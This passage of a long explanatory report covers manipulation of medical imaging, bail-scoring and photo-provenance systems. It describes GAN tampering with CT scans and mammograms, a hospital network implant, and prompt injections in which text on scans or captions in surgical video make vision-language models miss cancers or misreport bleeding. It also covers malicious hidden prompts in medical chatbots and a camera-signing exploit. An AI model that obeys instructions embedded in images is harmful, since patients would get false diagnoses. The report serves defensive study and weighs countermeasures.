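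The preprint also tested visible patches, which an attacker can design once and use on any image. Patches made without access to the model reduced accuracy to below 10% on all three tasks, while patches cut from real images of the disease left it between 67.5% and 92.1%. An eye doctor could in theory stick an adversarial patch on his camera's lens to make an outside company's model find disease in every patient. However, the researchers only added their patches digitally, and the licence-plate rims showed how much an attack can weaken in the physical world. A patch on a fixed medical camera would be distorted less than a rim on the road, but anyone who looked at the photographs would see it.

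The weakest part of the argument is its prediction that insurers will demand an algorithm's confirmation before they pay, which the preprint calls "seemingly inevitable". The skin and eye frauds only make sense if this happens. Doctors who want to overcharge can already do so more easily by picking the combination of billing codes that pays best. The preprint mentions this too, and suggests that it is arguably an adversarial attack on the insurer's software.

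Slee (2019) objects in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning* that adversarial examples closely resemble the workarounds people use to fix a system's mistakes, and that the recommendations in *Science* may do more harm than good. Suppose an insurer's software wrongly refuses a drug because a doctor wrote "discomfort" instead of "pain". If the doctor rewrites the note, she is changing an input to get the output she wants, as a fraudster would, but her patient really is in pain. A filter that blocked every such change would leave the software's mistakes in place.

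### Cancers added to CT scans and removed from them

Mirsky and colleagues studied an attacker who has to break in. With a hospital's permission, they waited one night until the cleaning staff opened the doors, then found the CT scanner's room. They connected a Raspberry Pi, a computer about the size of a bank card, between the scanner's workstation and the network. They had glued a copy of the manufacturer's logo to the device. Installing it took 30 seconds, and they could then control it by Wi-Fi from the waiting room, about 20 metres away.

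Researchers scanned a medical dummy to test what their device could read from the hospital's network. The scanner's workstation sent the scan over the network twice, once openly and once through a connection that should have encrypted it but didn't. Within ten minutes, the device had also collected the usernames and passwords of more than 27 staff members. The supplier of the hospital's archive software, which had over 2,000 installations, told the researchers that its customers didn't encrypt this traffic because doing so was "not common practice".

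The software altered the scans with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks trained against each other. One produces fake images and the other is trained to tell them from real ones, so the fakes improve. To add a cancer, the software chooses a spot in the lung, cuts out a small cube around it and blanks the cube's centre. The GAN fills the gap with a tumour that fits the surrounding tissue. The software then adds noise to match the rest of the scan and pastes the cube back. A second GAN, trained on scans with only tiny harmless nodules, removes cancers in the same way. Training required only 888 scans from a free public collection and 26 hours per GAN on one graphics card.

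Three radiologists with two, five and seven years' experience then read 100 scans, of which 70 were altered. For the first 80, they didn't know that anyone had tampered with the scans. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with an added tumour and found no cancer in 94% of those whose tumours the software had removed. They thought a third of the added tumours needed immediate surgery or a biopsy. According to the paper, every altered scan also fooled a cancer-screening model that had won a $1 million competition.

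The researchers then explained the attack and asked the radiologists to look for fakes in the last 20 scans. The added cancers still fooled them 60% of the time and the removals 87%. The paper's results section gives 70% and 90%, apparently because it includes the screening model in the average. The warning helped with added cancers, but each radiologist saw only five of them here, so the 60% is nine of 15 readings.

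The realism of the fake tumours mattered a great deal. When the researchers simply pasted ready-made tumours into ten scans, the one radiologist they asked to look for fakes caught all ten, but also labelled three of the ten genuine scans as fake.

### The mammogram study

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, ran a larger test with mammograms. They trained a model to detect breast cancer and used GANs to insert cancerous tissue into healthy images or remove it from others. The model had classified 363 of the original test images correctly, but it misdiagnosed 251 of them (69.1%) after they were altered. Removing a cancer worked in 42 of 44 cases, and inserting one worked in 209 of 319.

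Unlike an adversarial example, an image with an inserted tumour really does look like cancer, so in a sense the model reads it correctly. Zhou and colleagues tested how well the model separated images that looked cancerous from images that looked healthy, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.82 on real images and 0.94 on the fakes, so the fakes were, if anything, clearer examples. Making a model more robust to small changes would not help, because a perfect model would make the same diagnosis, so the hospital has to detect that somebody altered the image.

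Five breast-imaging radiologists tried to pick out the fakes by eye in a set of 436 images, half of them fake, and spotted between 29% and 71% of them. They then studied 100 pairs of real and altered images before a second test with new images. Two of the five got clearly better at spotting fakes, two hardly changed, and the least experienced fell from 44% to 27%. One of the two who improved went from 51% to 65%, but correctly recognised only 49% of the real images, down from 65%.

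Radiologists would do worse in a real clinic, where fakes are presumably rare. The best reader in the study caught 71% of the fakes and wrongly rejected 6% of the real images. If one mammogram in 10,000 were altered, this reader would probably catch it, but she would also reject about 600 real ones, too many for any hospital to investigate. Fewer than one in 800 of her rejections would be correct. However, the readers in the study saw single images at reduced resolution. A radiologist who can look at last year's mammogram has a better chance of noticing that a tumour has vanished.

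Both studies used image generators that are now old, and Zhou and colleagues expected later ones to produce fakes that are harder to spot. The text attacks studied more recently need no image generator.

### Words written on a scan

A vision-language model reads images and text together and answers in text. If a scan has words on it, the model reads those too, so an attacker can alter the diagnosis by adding words to the scan.

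Clusmann and colleagues tested attacks using images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. They used CT, MRI and ultrasound scans, photographs of skin, pictures from inside the gut, and microscope slides. They asked four models to describe each image and made 594 attacks by adding an instruction to say that the organ looked healthy. They put this instruction in the question sent with the image, on the image itself, or on an image they gave the model just before. On the images, they wrote it in large clear letters, in letters that barely differed from the background, or in tiny type.

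GPT-4o missed 22% of the cancers without an attack and 89% with one. The miss rate rose from 17% to 57% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 35% to 70% for Claude 3 Opus, and from 41% to 92% for Reka Core. The study calculates its attack success rate by subtracting the miss rate without an attack from the miss rate with one, which gives 67% for GPT-4o. This understates the damage, since an attack can't make a model miss a cancer it would have missed anyway. GPT-4o found 78% of the cancers without an attack and only 11% with one, so it lost about 86% of those it would have found.

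Low-contrast text, which a doctor would easily overlook, worked about as well as clear text on GPT-4o and Reka Core but was much less effective on the two Claude models. Instructions on the preceding image also did less harm overall.

The researchers tested two defences, alone and together. One was a prompt that told the model to behave ethically, and the other was a second copy of the model that looked for malicious content and could replace the first copy's answer. Neither defence helped three of the models. The ethical prompt reduced the success rate of attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, which is still far too high for a cancer diagnosis.

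Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, moved from still images to video. They used 100 short clips of operations and colonoscopies and asked four models questions such as whether there was any bleeding or whether a needle was still inside the patient. They attacked each clip in five ways. One attack put a false statement in the question. The other four put a small caption, such as "Bleeding detection: Active; Status: No bleeding detected", in the corner of the video during the first frame, the last frame, the first half or the whole clip. They ran each attack three times on each model, for a total of 6,000 attempts. The table shows the share of correct answers for three of the five attacks.

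| Model | No attack | False statement in the question | Caption in first frame only | Caption throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 71% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 61% | 22% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 39% | 16% |
| o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 44% | 24% |

Most of the clips ran at 25 frames a second, so the surgeon would be unlikely to notice a caption that appeared in a single frame. Such a caption still reduced the accuracy of Qwen 2.5-VL from 70% to 39%. In a separate test with clips of bleeding, a caption that looked like an ordinary readout from the operating equipment fooled o4-mini-high as often as the obvious one did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that having people watch the screen is not enough protection.

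False captions could also cause false alarms. On ten clips without bleeding, a caption claiming that bleeding had been detected reduced Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 70% to 3%. The yes-or-no tasks in the main experiment could not reveal false alarms because every clip contained the sponge, needle, polyp or bleeding in question, so a model that always answered yes would have scored 100%.

The captions contained false reports rather than instructions, so they resemble a bystander's planted claim in a police recording more than the hidden orders in court filings. A model that perfectly separated instructions from data could still accept a caption as true, and this wouldn't be foolish, since operating-theatre screens do show readings from other devices. The false statements in the question are a less convincing attack. A model has some reason to accept a statement from the hospital's own software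 that no sponge is present, and an attacker who can rewrite the question already has extensive access to the system.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test any dedicated defence, but they suggest checking each frame for unexpected text before it reaches the model and watching for contradictions in the model's reasoning. In attacks on the bleeding clips, asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy from 42% to 67% but lowered o4-mini-high's from 50% to 37%.

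Both studies tested general-purpose models that developers have since replaced with newer generations. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro and sometimes warned that the caption didn't match the video, so newer models may well do better still. The very low failure rate that OpenAI reports for Astra isn't specific to medical images, so it doesn't settle whether they do. Zhang and colleagues want regulators to require tests of this kind before they approve a medical tool, and Finlayson and colleagues asked for much the same in *Science* seven years earlier.

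The company that supplies a tool can also write to its input, because it composes a prompt that goes to the model with each question and that the doctor never sees. *Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models in Medicine* used notes from 1,200 patients to test prompts of this kind, which were meant to make GPT-4 discourage COVID-19 vaccination, promote the painkiller ibuprofen and order unnecessary scans. A closely related study, *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, found that manipulated models recommended ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease. It lists drug companies and healthcare providers among those who might exploit such methods.

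### Whether anyone would bother

An attacker inside a hospital's network has simpler ways to do harm than altering scans. The Raspberry Pi collected staff passwords in ten minutes. With those, a criminal might be able to read private records, delete scans or lock the archive and demand a ransom, all without training a neural network. Someone who wanted to hurt a particular patient might do better to change a drug dose. Gilmer and colleagues raised the same objection about the stop sign, which an attacker can knock over.

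This objection works well against the more dramatic scenarios in the CT-GAN paper, such as adding a fake cancer to a politician's scan so that he withdraws from an election. It works less well against fraud. A dishonest doctor or patient wants a payment rather than chaos, and needs evidence that looks genuine, which locking the archive would not provide. Mirsky and colleagues describe a man who takes out disability insurance, fakes a car accident, and adds a small brain haemorrhage or a spinal fracture to his own scan.

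Altering the scan can also be the best way for a criminal to avoid detection. A report changed after it was written no longer matches the image, and the radiologist may remember the original. But if the criminal alters the scan before the radiologist reads it, the radiologist unknowingly writes a false report that matches the image.

Not every attacker needs to break into the network. In 2019, a quick search of Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, found 1,849 DICOM servers and 842 image archive servers. Mirsky and colleagues don't say how many of these a stranger could have accessed, but they cite a researcher at the security company McAfee who had shown how to view and modify a patient's scans through web portals of this kind.

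Images from outside the hospital are probably an attacker's easiest way in. Hospitals routinely accept scans from other clinics, sometimes on an unprotected disc that the patient carries. They have to accept these files even though they can't fully trust them, because repeating the scans would cost more and, for CT, expose patients to more radiation. A patient with a grudge or an insurance claim could add a line of pale text to a file on such a disc at home, without having to get past the hospital's security.

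These studies report no malicious attacks on clinical AI tools, only attacks by the researchers themselves. The Berkman Klein Center wrote in 2019 that adversarial examples had "yet to make a significant impact in the wild". In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues still found little evidence about how common prompt injection is in practice or what harm it does. Attacks may have gone unnoticed, however, because a successful one would look like an ordinary missed cancer, and the models in the oncology study missed between 17% and 41% of cancers without any attack.

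### What a signature on a scan protects

Mirsky and colleagues consider a digital signature the best way to detect an altered scan. The scanner computes a short code from the contents of the file and signs it with a secret key. The radiologist's viewing program checks the signed code against the file using the matching public key, and the check fails if even one pixel has changed. The DICOM format already has a place for such signatures, and some suppliers of archive software offer the feature, but the researchers had never seen a hospital use it. A signature would have exposed the Raspberry Pi's changes. It would also expose changes to scans stored in the archive, which encrypting network traffic would not.

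A signature protects an image only if the receiving software checks it. If a viewing program ignores signatures, or accepts unsigned files without warning, an attacker can bypass the protection by removing the signature. Hospitals with old scanners may have to accept unsigned files for years. The AI tool also needs to check signatures. If other software shrinks or converts the image before the model reads it, the original signature no longer matches the new file, so that software has to check the signature first and then protect its own output.

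A signature also can't reveal changes made before the scanner signs the image or after the viewing program checks it. If signing takes place on the scanner's workstation, malware there could alter the image first. Malware in the viewing program could show the radiologist a different picture from the one that passed the check. A scan from another clinic may carry that clinic's valid signature and still contain a false caption that someone there added before signing.

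In their preprint, Finlayson and colleagues propose a similar safeguard, in which the imaging device stores a hash, a short code computed from the image, as soon as it takes the picture. They point out that a patch on the lens would defeat this, because the patch is already in the picture when the device computes the code. A patch would defeat a signature for the same reason, but a signature would stop the dermatologist from adding noise to his photographs afterwards, as long as he couldn't access the camera's key.

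They also suggest sending the raw images to an independent company for analysis, so that neither the doctor nor the insurer could alter them on the way. They compare this to the US federal rules for handling laboratory samples. Sending the images out this way would deal with much of the billing fraud they describe, but the doctor would still decide what to put in front of the camera.

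## Bail scores and police databases written only by officials

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a tool that helps American judges decide whether to release someone before trial, takes almost no input from outsiders, whereas hospitals have to accept files that patients bring in. Police officers, court clerks and judges write the records the PSA uses, and pretrial staff look them up. Anyone who wants to distort its scores with false information therefore generally has to be an official.

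### Nine factors from official records

The PSA is a table of points, far simpler than a neural network. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) lists the points, which researchers derived from 1.5 million past cases across the United States. The points estimate how likely a released person is to miss a court hearing, and how likely the police are to arrest that person again, for any offence or for a violent one.

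| Factor | Missed hearing | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 23 at arrest | – | 2 | – |
| Current charge is violent | – | – | 2, or 3 if aged 20 or younger |
| Another charge already pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 for a conviction of either kind | 1 | 1 for a conviction of either kind |
| Earlier felony conviction | (as above) | 1 | (as above) |
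| Earlier violent convictions | – | 1 for one or two, 2 for more | 1 for one or two, 2 for more |
| Missed hearings in the past two years | 2 for one, 4 for more | 1 for one, 2 for more | – |
| Missed hearings before that | 1 | – | – |
| Earlier jail or prison sentence of 14 days or more | – | 2 | – |

The first two totals become scores from 1 to 6. *PSA Scoring Grids*, from the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL), gives the conversion. For example, a new-arrest total of three or four points becomes a score of 3. The third total produces only a violence flag, which appears at four or more points.

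All nine PSA factors are in official records, so nobody has to interview the defendant. This makes the assessment quick and gives the defendant little opportunity to lie. The *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022), from APPR, which helps courts use the tool, forbids staff to use anything the defendant tells them.

COMPAS, another risk tool, also uses a questionnaire, part of which relies on the defendant's own answers. A defendant who realises what a question about drug use is for has an obvious reason to play down their use. But an interview can also provide true information that no database holds, and the PSA gives that up.

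Defendants can influence even the PSA through the date of birth they give. Being under 23 adds two points, and some people have used different dates of birth at different arrests. Staff normally use the date in the jail's system, but the manual tells them to choose another if the evidence is compelling, as when someone listed as 21 has an adult arrest record spanning ten years.

APPR's *Implementing the PSA* lists Arizona, Kentucky, New Jersey and Utah as having adopted the PSA statewide. Many counties elsewhere also use it, and El Dorado County in California adopted it in 2026. An undated count in *Where are PRAI being used* found 11 whole states and 178 counties in other states using the PSA, COMPAS or another common national tool.

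### One arrest with and without a robbery charge

Suppose the police arrest a 30-year-old man for taking a jacket from a shop, and a guard says the man pushed past him at the door. The man has one earlier misdemeanour conviction, for which a judge sentenced him to 30 days in jail. He has no pending charges and has never missed a hearing. The officer could book him for theft alone, or for theft and robbery.

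If theft is the only charge, his conviction gives him one point on the scale for missing a hearing, which converts to a score of 2. On the scale for a new arrest, he gets one point for the conviction and two for the jail sentence, which convert to a score of 3. He also has one point towards the violence flag. *The impact of overbooking on a pre-trial risk assessment tool* (Lum, Boudin and Price, 2020) sets out the local rules that San Francisco used to turn scores into advice for the judge. Under those rules, scores of 2 and 3 led to the lightest of four recommendations, release with court reminders and no active supervision.

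If the officer adds robbery, the two scores stay the same, because neither depends on the current charge. The violence total rises from one to three, still one point short of the flag. But San Francisco's rules listed charges that overrode the scores, and robbery was one of them, so the recommendation changes to "Release Not Recommended", the strictest of the four.

Local officials chose the override as a policy, and it didn't come from the PSA's statistics. Lum and colleagues worry that judges may take the recommendation as evidence that the man is dangerous, when all that has changed is what the officer told the jail.

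The officer had wide discretion over the charge, with virtually no oversight. The district attorney took about 48 hours to decide which charges to keep, but the PSA report was ready within 24 hours, too early to reflect that decision. Waiting for it would have kept everyone in jail longer, including the people the tool was supposed to get out quickly.

The manual now tells staff to update the assessment if a charge changes from violent to non-violent, which helps only if the judge hasn't already acted on the old version. The revised PSA also no longer recommends detention or includes overrides as a formal step. A county can still add guidance that puts anyone with a serious violent charge at the highest level of supervision, whatever the scores. San Francisco was still using the older PSA when Lum and colleagues wrote.

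### How often unproven charges mattered

Lum and colleagues measured how often booked charges that led to no conviction made the recommendation stricter. They collected PSA forms for clients of San Francisco's public defender from a pilot in 2016 and 2017, and matched 1,916 of them to court records. They wrote code that applied the city's rules, and it reproduced 97.4% of the original recommendations. They ran the code twice for each person, first with every charge the police had booked and then with only the charges that ended in a conviction.

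The courts had dealt with every charge in 88.3% of the cases. In 27.4% of these, or about 460 people, the booked charges produced a stricter recommendation than the proven ones did. The automatic "Release Not Recommended" applied to 29.4% of cases based on the booked charges and 8.7% based on the proven ones.

The 27.4% doesn't measure police misconduct, because some defendants had probably done what the police said, but prosecutors couldn't prove it or accepted a plea to something else. The study also ignored guilty pleas in a defendant's other cases. Removing the cases where this mattered lowered the figures, though the overall pattern held. But a high initial charge can lead prosecutors to offer a harsher plea deal, and people in jail are more likely to plead guilty. An inflated charge may therefore end in a conviction, and the study would then count the charge as justified.

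The sample was also small and came from one city. Boudin wasn't neutral, since he worked for the public defender, whose clients the tool scores. But once an unproven charge is defined, the calculation leaves little room for bias.

The results by race show how a formula can mask an input error. Unproven charges triggered the automatic "Release Not Recommended" for 24.5% of Black defendants and 18.1% of others, but they made the final recommendation stricter about equally often (27.2% and 27.5%). Black defendants more often had scores that already put them at or near the strictest level, where another charge could add little. A city that relaxed its thresholds could therefore create a racial gap in the effect of overcharging.

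Lum and colleagues point out that an officer who wanted to keep someone in jail could choose the more serious of two arguable charges. They didn't test whether any officer had done so.

### False gang entries in Los Angeles

In July 2020, prosecutors charged three Los Angeles police officers with falsifying the cards that officers fill in after interviewing people they stop. They charged three more officers a few months later. The Los Angeles Times' *Cases against LAPD officers accused of making false gang claims fall apart* (2022) reports that, of the first three, Braxton Shaw was accused of falsifying 43 cards, Michael Coblentz seven and Nicolas Martinez two. The cards recorded that people had admitted to being gang members. According to prosecutors, body-camera footage showed that they had made no such admission or had denied it outright. Some of the names went into CalGang, a state database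 of suspected gang members.

The officers were authorised users of the system, and they had an incentive to report interviews with gang members. The Los Angeles Times article *LAPD officer pleads no contest to falsely identifying people as gang members* (2024) reports that the department used these interviews as one measure of productivity. The officers' unit, the Metropolitan Division, made up about 4% of the force but produced more than 20% of its cards over 18 months.

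Only Shaw was convicted. On 25 July 2024 he pleaded no contest to six counts of filing a false report. Under the plea deal, he would serve two years' probation, do 250 hours of community service and give up his certification as a police officer. The courts dismissed the charges against the other five. The dismissals don't prove that the cards were accurate, but an officer could have filed a wrong card without lying. Shaw's lawyer had argued that he relied on information from other officers.

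The damage extended beyond the database to criminal cases. In December 2020 a judge dismissed 15 cases involving the accused officers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Judge dismisses 15 cases involving LAPD officers implicated in gang-framing scandal* (2020). KFI AM 640's *15 Cases Dismissed Following Charges Filed Against LAPD Officers* (2020) reports that 24 cases had been dismissed by then, with hundreds more under review. The district attorney told her prosecutors to check any information from an interview card against other evidence, such as video, and the police department stopped adding names to CalGang.

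Gang membership isn't one of the PSA's nine factors, so a false card can't change a bail score directly. It could change the score indirectly if officers who believe the card stop the person more often and arrest him for something else.

### Lies, overcharging and clerical errors

Suppose a PSA report lists the current charge as violent. The officer may have falsely reported a punch, or honestly chosen the more serious of two charges that both seemed to fit. A clerk may have typed the wrong section of the penal code. Each adds the same two points towards the violence flag, and no improvement to the formula would reveal which one happened.

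Clerical errors can also make someone look safer than he is. On 11 July 2017, a San Francisco judge followed the PSA's recommendation and released Lamonte Mims, whom the police had arrested for gun possession a week earlier. Five days later, Mims and an accomplice robbed and killed the photographer Edward French. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Fantasy Decuir and Lamonte Mims Sentenced to Life* records their convictions for murder.

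KPBS's *Did A Bail Reform Algorithm Contribute To This San Francisco Man's Murder?* (2017) reports that the head of the non-profit that ran the tool said her staff had apparently miscounted the days Mims had spent in jail. He had served three months, well over the PSA's 14-day threshold, so the mistake probably left two points off his total. Two more points raise the new-arrest score by one unless it is already at its maximum. The judge also had Mims's criminal record, which could have exposed the mistake.

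APPR now forbids staff to calculate scores by hand. This prevents arithmetic errors, but the San Francisco error seems to have come from misreading a record, and software will still calculate a score from a wrong entry. A second person who looks up the nine factors independently would have a better chance of catching a misread record.

That wouldn't catch an officer who lies, since both people would read the same false record. Catching him takes evidence he didn't write, such as the body-camera footage in Los Angeles. Overcharging is harder to establish because each charge may be defensible on its own. Lum and colleagues suggest comparing how often officers choose the higher and lower of two similar charges.

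Such a comparison can make a blameless officer look suspicious. Suppose officers who have to choose between theft and robbery normally choose robbery a quarter of the time, and one officer chooses it in ten of 20 arrests. The probability of a result at least that high by chance is about 1.4%, so in a force of 400, five or six blameless officers would look just as suspicious. The figure would be a good reason to watch some of his footage, but not enough to justify punishing him.

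### False records as training data

A false record can do wider damage when developers train a model on it, because it may then affect predictions about people it doesn't mention. Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) make this argument in *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions* about predictive policing, in which departments use software that forecasts crime to decide where to send officers. In an early draft, they include falsified reports and planted evidence among the practices that corrupt police data.

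Richardson and colleagues studied 13 places where the federal government had found unlawful or failing police practices and the police department also used predictive software. MuckRock's *Predictive policing in DOJ-cited jurisdictions is bad policy, AI Now says* reports that nine of them used data from periods of unreliable policing. The researchers conclude that systems built on such data "cannot escape the legacies" of the policing behind it, and that the suppliers' assurances aren't good enough.

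The overlap shows that misleading records could have reached the software, but not how much they changed the forecasts. "Cannot escape" also seems a little strong, since a developer who knew which records were false could remove them. But developers usually don't know, and even prosecutors in Los Angeles, who had video, failed to convict five of the six officers they charged.

Records can also mislead a model even when every entry is true. Suppose two districts each have 100 thefts a month, but the police record 40 in the one they patrol heavily and 20 in the other. Software trained on those records would send more patrols to the first district, where the police would then record even more thefts.

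The PSA has a version of this problem because it predicts arrests, and the police decide whom to arrest. California requires counties to validate their pretrial tools every three years. *Validation of the PSA in San Francisco* does this partly by comparing the scores with later arrests. If the police arrest one group more readily than another for the same conduct, the comparison will make that group's higher scores look justified.

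### What a defendant can challenge

Official records have advantages over a public chat window. Few people can write them, a court can usually find out who did, and the defendant can dispute them. APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022) requires each report to show the result for every factor as well as the three scores, so a lawyer who sees an earlier felony conviction listed can check whether it exists. The manual excludes convictions that a court has overturned or expunged.

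A defendant can't always correct a score by showing that a record is misleading. If he says he missed a hearing because he was in hospital, staff must still count the absence. They also count it when nothing confirms that he received the summons. If he missed hearings in two cases on the same day, they count two failures, which is enough to raise a missed-hearing score from 1 to 4. His lawyer can explain this to the judge, but the score stays the same.

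It's even harder to dispute a new charge in time. Lum and colleagues suggest involving a defence advocate earlier, but concede that the police typically haven't written their report when the PSA is run, so the advocate would have little information beyond the charge itself.

How much this matters depends on what judges do with the scores. Eric Siddall, a Los Angeles prosecutor, told NPR (in a report carried by KPBS) that judges find it very hard to go against a tool that is "couched in science". Esthappan (2024) interviewed judges in four large criminal courts and found that they used scores selectively to justify their decisions. A wrong score might therefore change nothing, or it might give a judge a respectable reason to do what he already wanted to do. Lum and colleagues had no data on the judges' decisions, so their 27.4% doesn't measure the share of people who stayed in jail because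 of an unproven charge.

People also can't challenge a record unless they know it exists. The Los Angeles investigation began in 2019 because a woman in Van Nuys received a letter saying her son was a gang member. She went to a nearby police station, where a supervisor watched the footage and found that the officer's account was inaccurate. The department removed her son from the database. Without the letter, she would have had no reason to complain, and perhaps nobody would have watched the footage.

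## Signed photographs and disputed video evidence

Body camera footage exposed the false gang cards in Los Angeles because it didn't match what the officers had written. This check works only if the footage is genuine, and generative AI has made convincing fakes easy to make. Lars Daniel, a forensic examiner, describes AI-generated photographs of damage that got past an insurer's first review, and a fabricated video of a medical appointment that was used to support a disability claim. His article, first published in Forbes, appears in the agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which helps draft the rules on what evidence American federal courts admit.

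If nobody can tell from a picture whether it is real, it may still be possible to establish where it came from.

### How a camera signs a photograph

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for attaching a signed history to a file. Leica, Nikon, Sony and Canon have joined the coalition or related efforts.

When a camera that follows the standard takes a photograph, it first computes a hash of the picture, the same kind of short code that would protect a medical scan. If the hash is 256 bits long, an altered picture has about one chance in 10⁷⁷ of producing the same one. The camera then writes a series of statements about the picture, which C2PA's *Content Credentials* calls assertions. They include the hash and can include details of the camera. The camera combines them into a record called a claim and signs it with its secret, or private, key:

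signature = sign(private key, claim)

Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, which can't produce new signatures. The file also contains a certificate that states whose key it is. An authority has signed this certificate, and a higher authority may have signed that authority's own certificate, so a checking program follows the chain upwards. ImgKey's *C2PA Trust List* explains that the cryptography is the same as in similar systems, and that C2PA adds a list of signers that programs should trust by default.

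If a forger changes the picture and replaces the recorded hash to match, the signature check fails, because the signature depends on every assertion, including the hash. The forger can sign the new record with his own key, but its certificates won't trace back to anyone on the list.

Honest editing also changes a photograph's pixels. When a newspaper crops a signed photograph, its editing program can compute a new hash, record the crop, and sign a new claim with its own key. It keeps the camera's record inside the new one so that a checking program can trace the history. A program that doesn't support the standard breaks the match between the hash and the picture, or drops the record. For such cases, ImgKey's *C2PA manifest structure* describes a looser link, either a watermark or a fingerprint of the picture's appearance, that survives changes too small to see. This can reconnect a compressed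 copy with its record, but it can't show that every byte is the same.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that a particular key signed these bytes and that nobody has changed them since. The scene may still be false. A photographer can stage an accident and sign the picture, and a signing camera would have recorded the stickers on Li's stop sign. The accuracy of the edit history also depends on the program that wrote it. The signature shows that the program recorded a crop, but not that the crop was the only change.

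A signature also doesn't make a picture safe for a model to read. Suppose a driver leaves a note on the dashboard of his damaged car telling the insurer's software to approve the full amount, then photographs the car with a signing camera. The signature will be valid, and a vision-language model that assesses the claim will receive the note as part of the image. Signatures on medical images have the same limitation, since they would protect a false caption that somebody added before signing.

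### Nikon's Z6III

In late August 2025, a software update added C2PA signing to Nikon's Z6III mirrorless camera, the first product to support the company's authenticity service. The service was meant mainly for news organisations and others who need a high level of trust. Nikon suspended it less than two weeks later.

The flaw was in multiple exposure, a function that lays one shot over another. Z System User's *Content Inauthentication* explains that a photographer could choose an existing raw file as the first shot, and the camera didn't check whether that file was authentic. If the photographer then added a second shot that contributed nothing, for instance by covering the lens, the camera would sign the combined image.

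Adam Horshack, who owned two Z6IIIs, discovered this using a raw file from the one without signing enabled. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III's C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported on 4 September that a picture made this way passed authentication checks. Nikon suspended the camera's C2PA function the next day, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025).

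Horshack's first forgery was a photograph of a screenshot. For the next, he used AI to make a picture of a pug flying an aeroplane, converted it into Nikon's raw format, and inserted the data into a real raw file. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that the camera signed an exact digital copy of the AI image, which then passed validation. The camera had signed the image with its own key, and nobody had stolen that key or broken the cryptography, but anyone who saw the signature would have assumed that the camera had also taken the picture.

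Suspending the service only stopped new users from installing certificates, so cameras that already had one could presumably go on signing. Nikon therefore decided to revoke every certificate it had issued, as Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* reports. Checking programs should reject a revoked certificate, but they can do so only if they check its revocation status, which is a separate step in validation under the C2PA standard. Heise online's *Photo news* reports that Horshack showed that other checking sites went on accepting his forgeries.

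Revocation also affects genuine photographs, because it applies to the certificate rather than to individual pictures. Suppose a photojournalist signed 500 genuine photographs with her Z6III in the service's first week. A checker that applies the revocation will now reject all of them. If a thief had stolen her key on a known date, a trusted time-stamp might have kept the pictures she signed before then valid. But the multiple exposure flaw was there from the start, so no signing date is safe. Nikon can't simply re-sign the genuine pictures, because it would need another way to identify them.

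Her photographs now have the same standing as ordinary unsigned pictures, and she can still support them with the original files, the camera and her own testimony. But an editor who sees a rejected signature may wrongly take it as a sign of forgery.

A better multiple-exposure feature would not stop someone from using a signing camera to photograph an AI image on a good monitor. Daniel says that an experienced examiner can often find traces of the screen. If the signed record includes the focusing distance, it may also show that a supposed mountain was half a metre from the lens. Horshack's later method was more dangerous because it produces an exact copy, with no glare or screen pattern to find.

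### Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield

Courts mostly have to judge recordings that have no signature. In March 2025, Ariel and Maridol Mendones asked a court in Alameda County, California, to decide their housing lawsuit against the property company Cushman & Wakefield in their favour without a trial. Austin's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* lists nine of their exhibits that Judge Victoria Kolakowski suspected were AI-generated fakes or had been altered.

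Two of the videos supposedly showed a witness called Geri Haas, and Kolakowski could compare them with a third that seemed to show the real Haas. In the suspect videos, the person spoke in a monotone with odd word choices, and the mouth movements didn't match the words. EDRM adds that the picture looped. In a still image supposedly taken by a doorbell camera, a man in colour stood against a black-and-white background.

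Other clues came from outside the pictures. At a hearing in June, Maridol Mendones said that some of the witnesses in the suspect exhibits had died or that she couldn't contact them. She also tried to blame Haas for one video, but her explanation apparently depended on Apple's AI features, which require at least an iPhone 15 Pro. The file's metadata listed an iPhone 6 Plus as the recording device. eDiscovery Today (2025) quotes Kolakowski as "assuming the veracity of the metadata", which was a sensible caution because people can edit ordinary metadata. The mismatch was better evidence against her explanation than evidence that the video was fake.

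On 9 September 2025, Kolakowski dismissed the case with prejudice, so the plaintiffs can't bring the same claims again. She wrote that she wanted to deter others. DDG's *When Deepfakes Enter the Courtroom* describes the order as significant.

The court was still suspicious of other exhibits, but didn't have the time, money or expertise to examine them. Daniel Capra, a law professor who drafts proposals for the advisory committee, called the fake video "one of the worst deepfakes ever". A better fake might have succeeded, especially if the court had lacked genuine video of the same witness.

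### Whether people or software can spot a fake

Convincing fakes are now easy to make. At a meeting of the advisory committee in October 2026, Devin Norder of Meta said people can't tell the output of recent leading models from real recordings. Shira Anderson of OpenAI doubted that any scientific method would be able to detect AI-generated images in the future. N+'s *OpenAI y Meta Advierten al Poder Judicial de EUA Sobre el Riesgo* reports both statements, which are expert opinions rather than test results.

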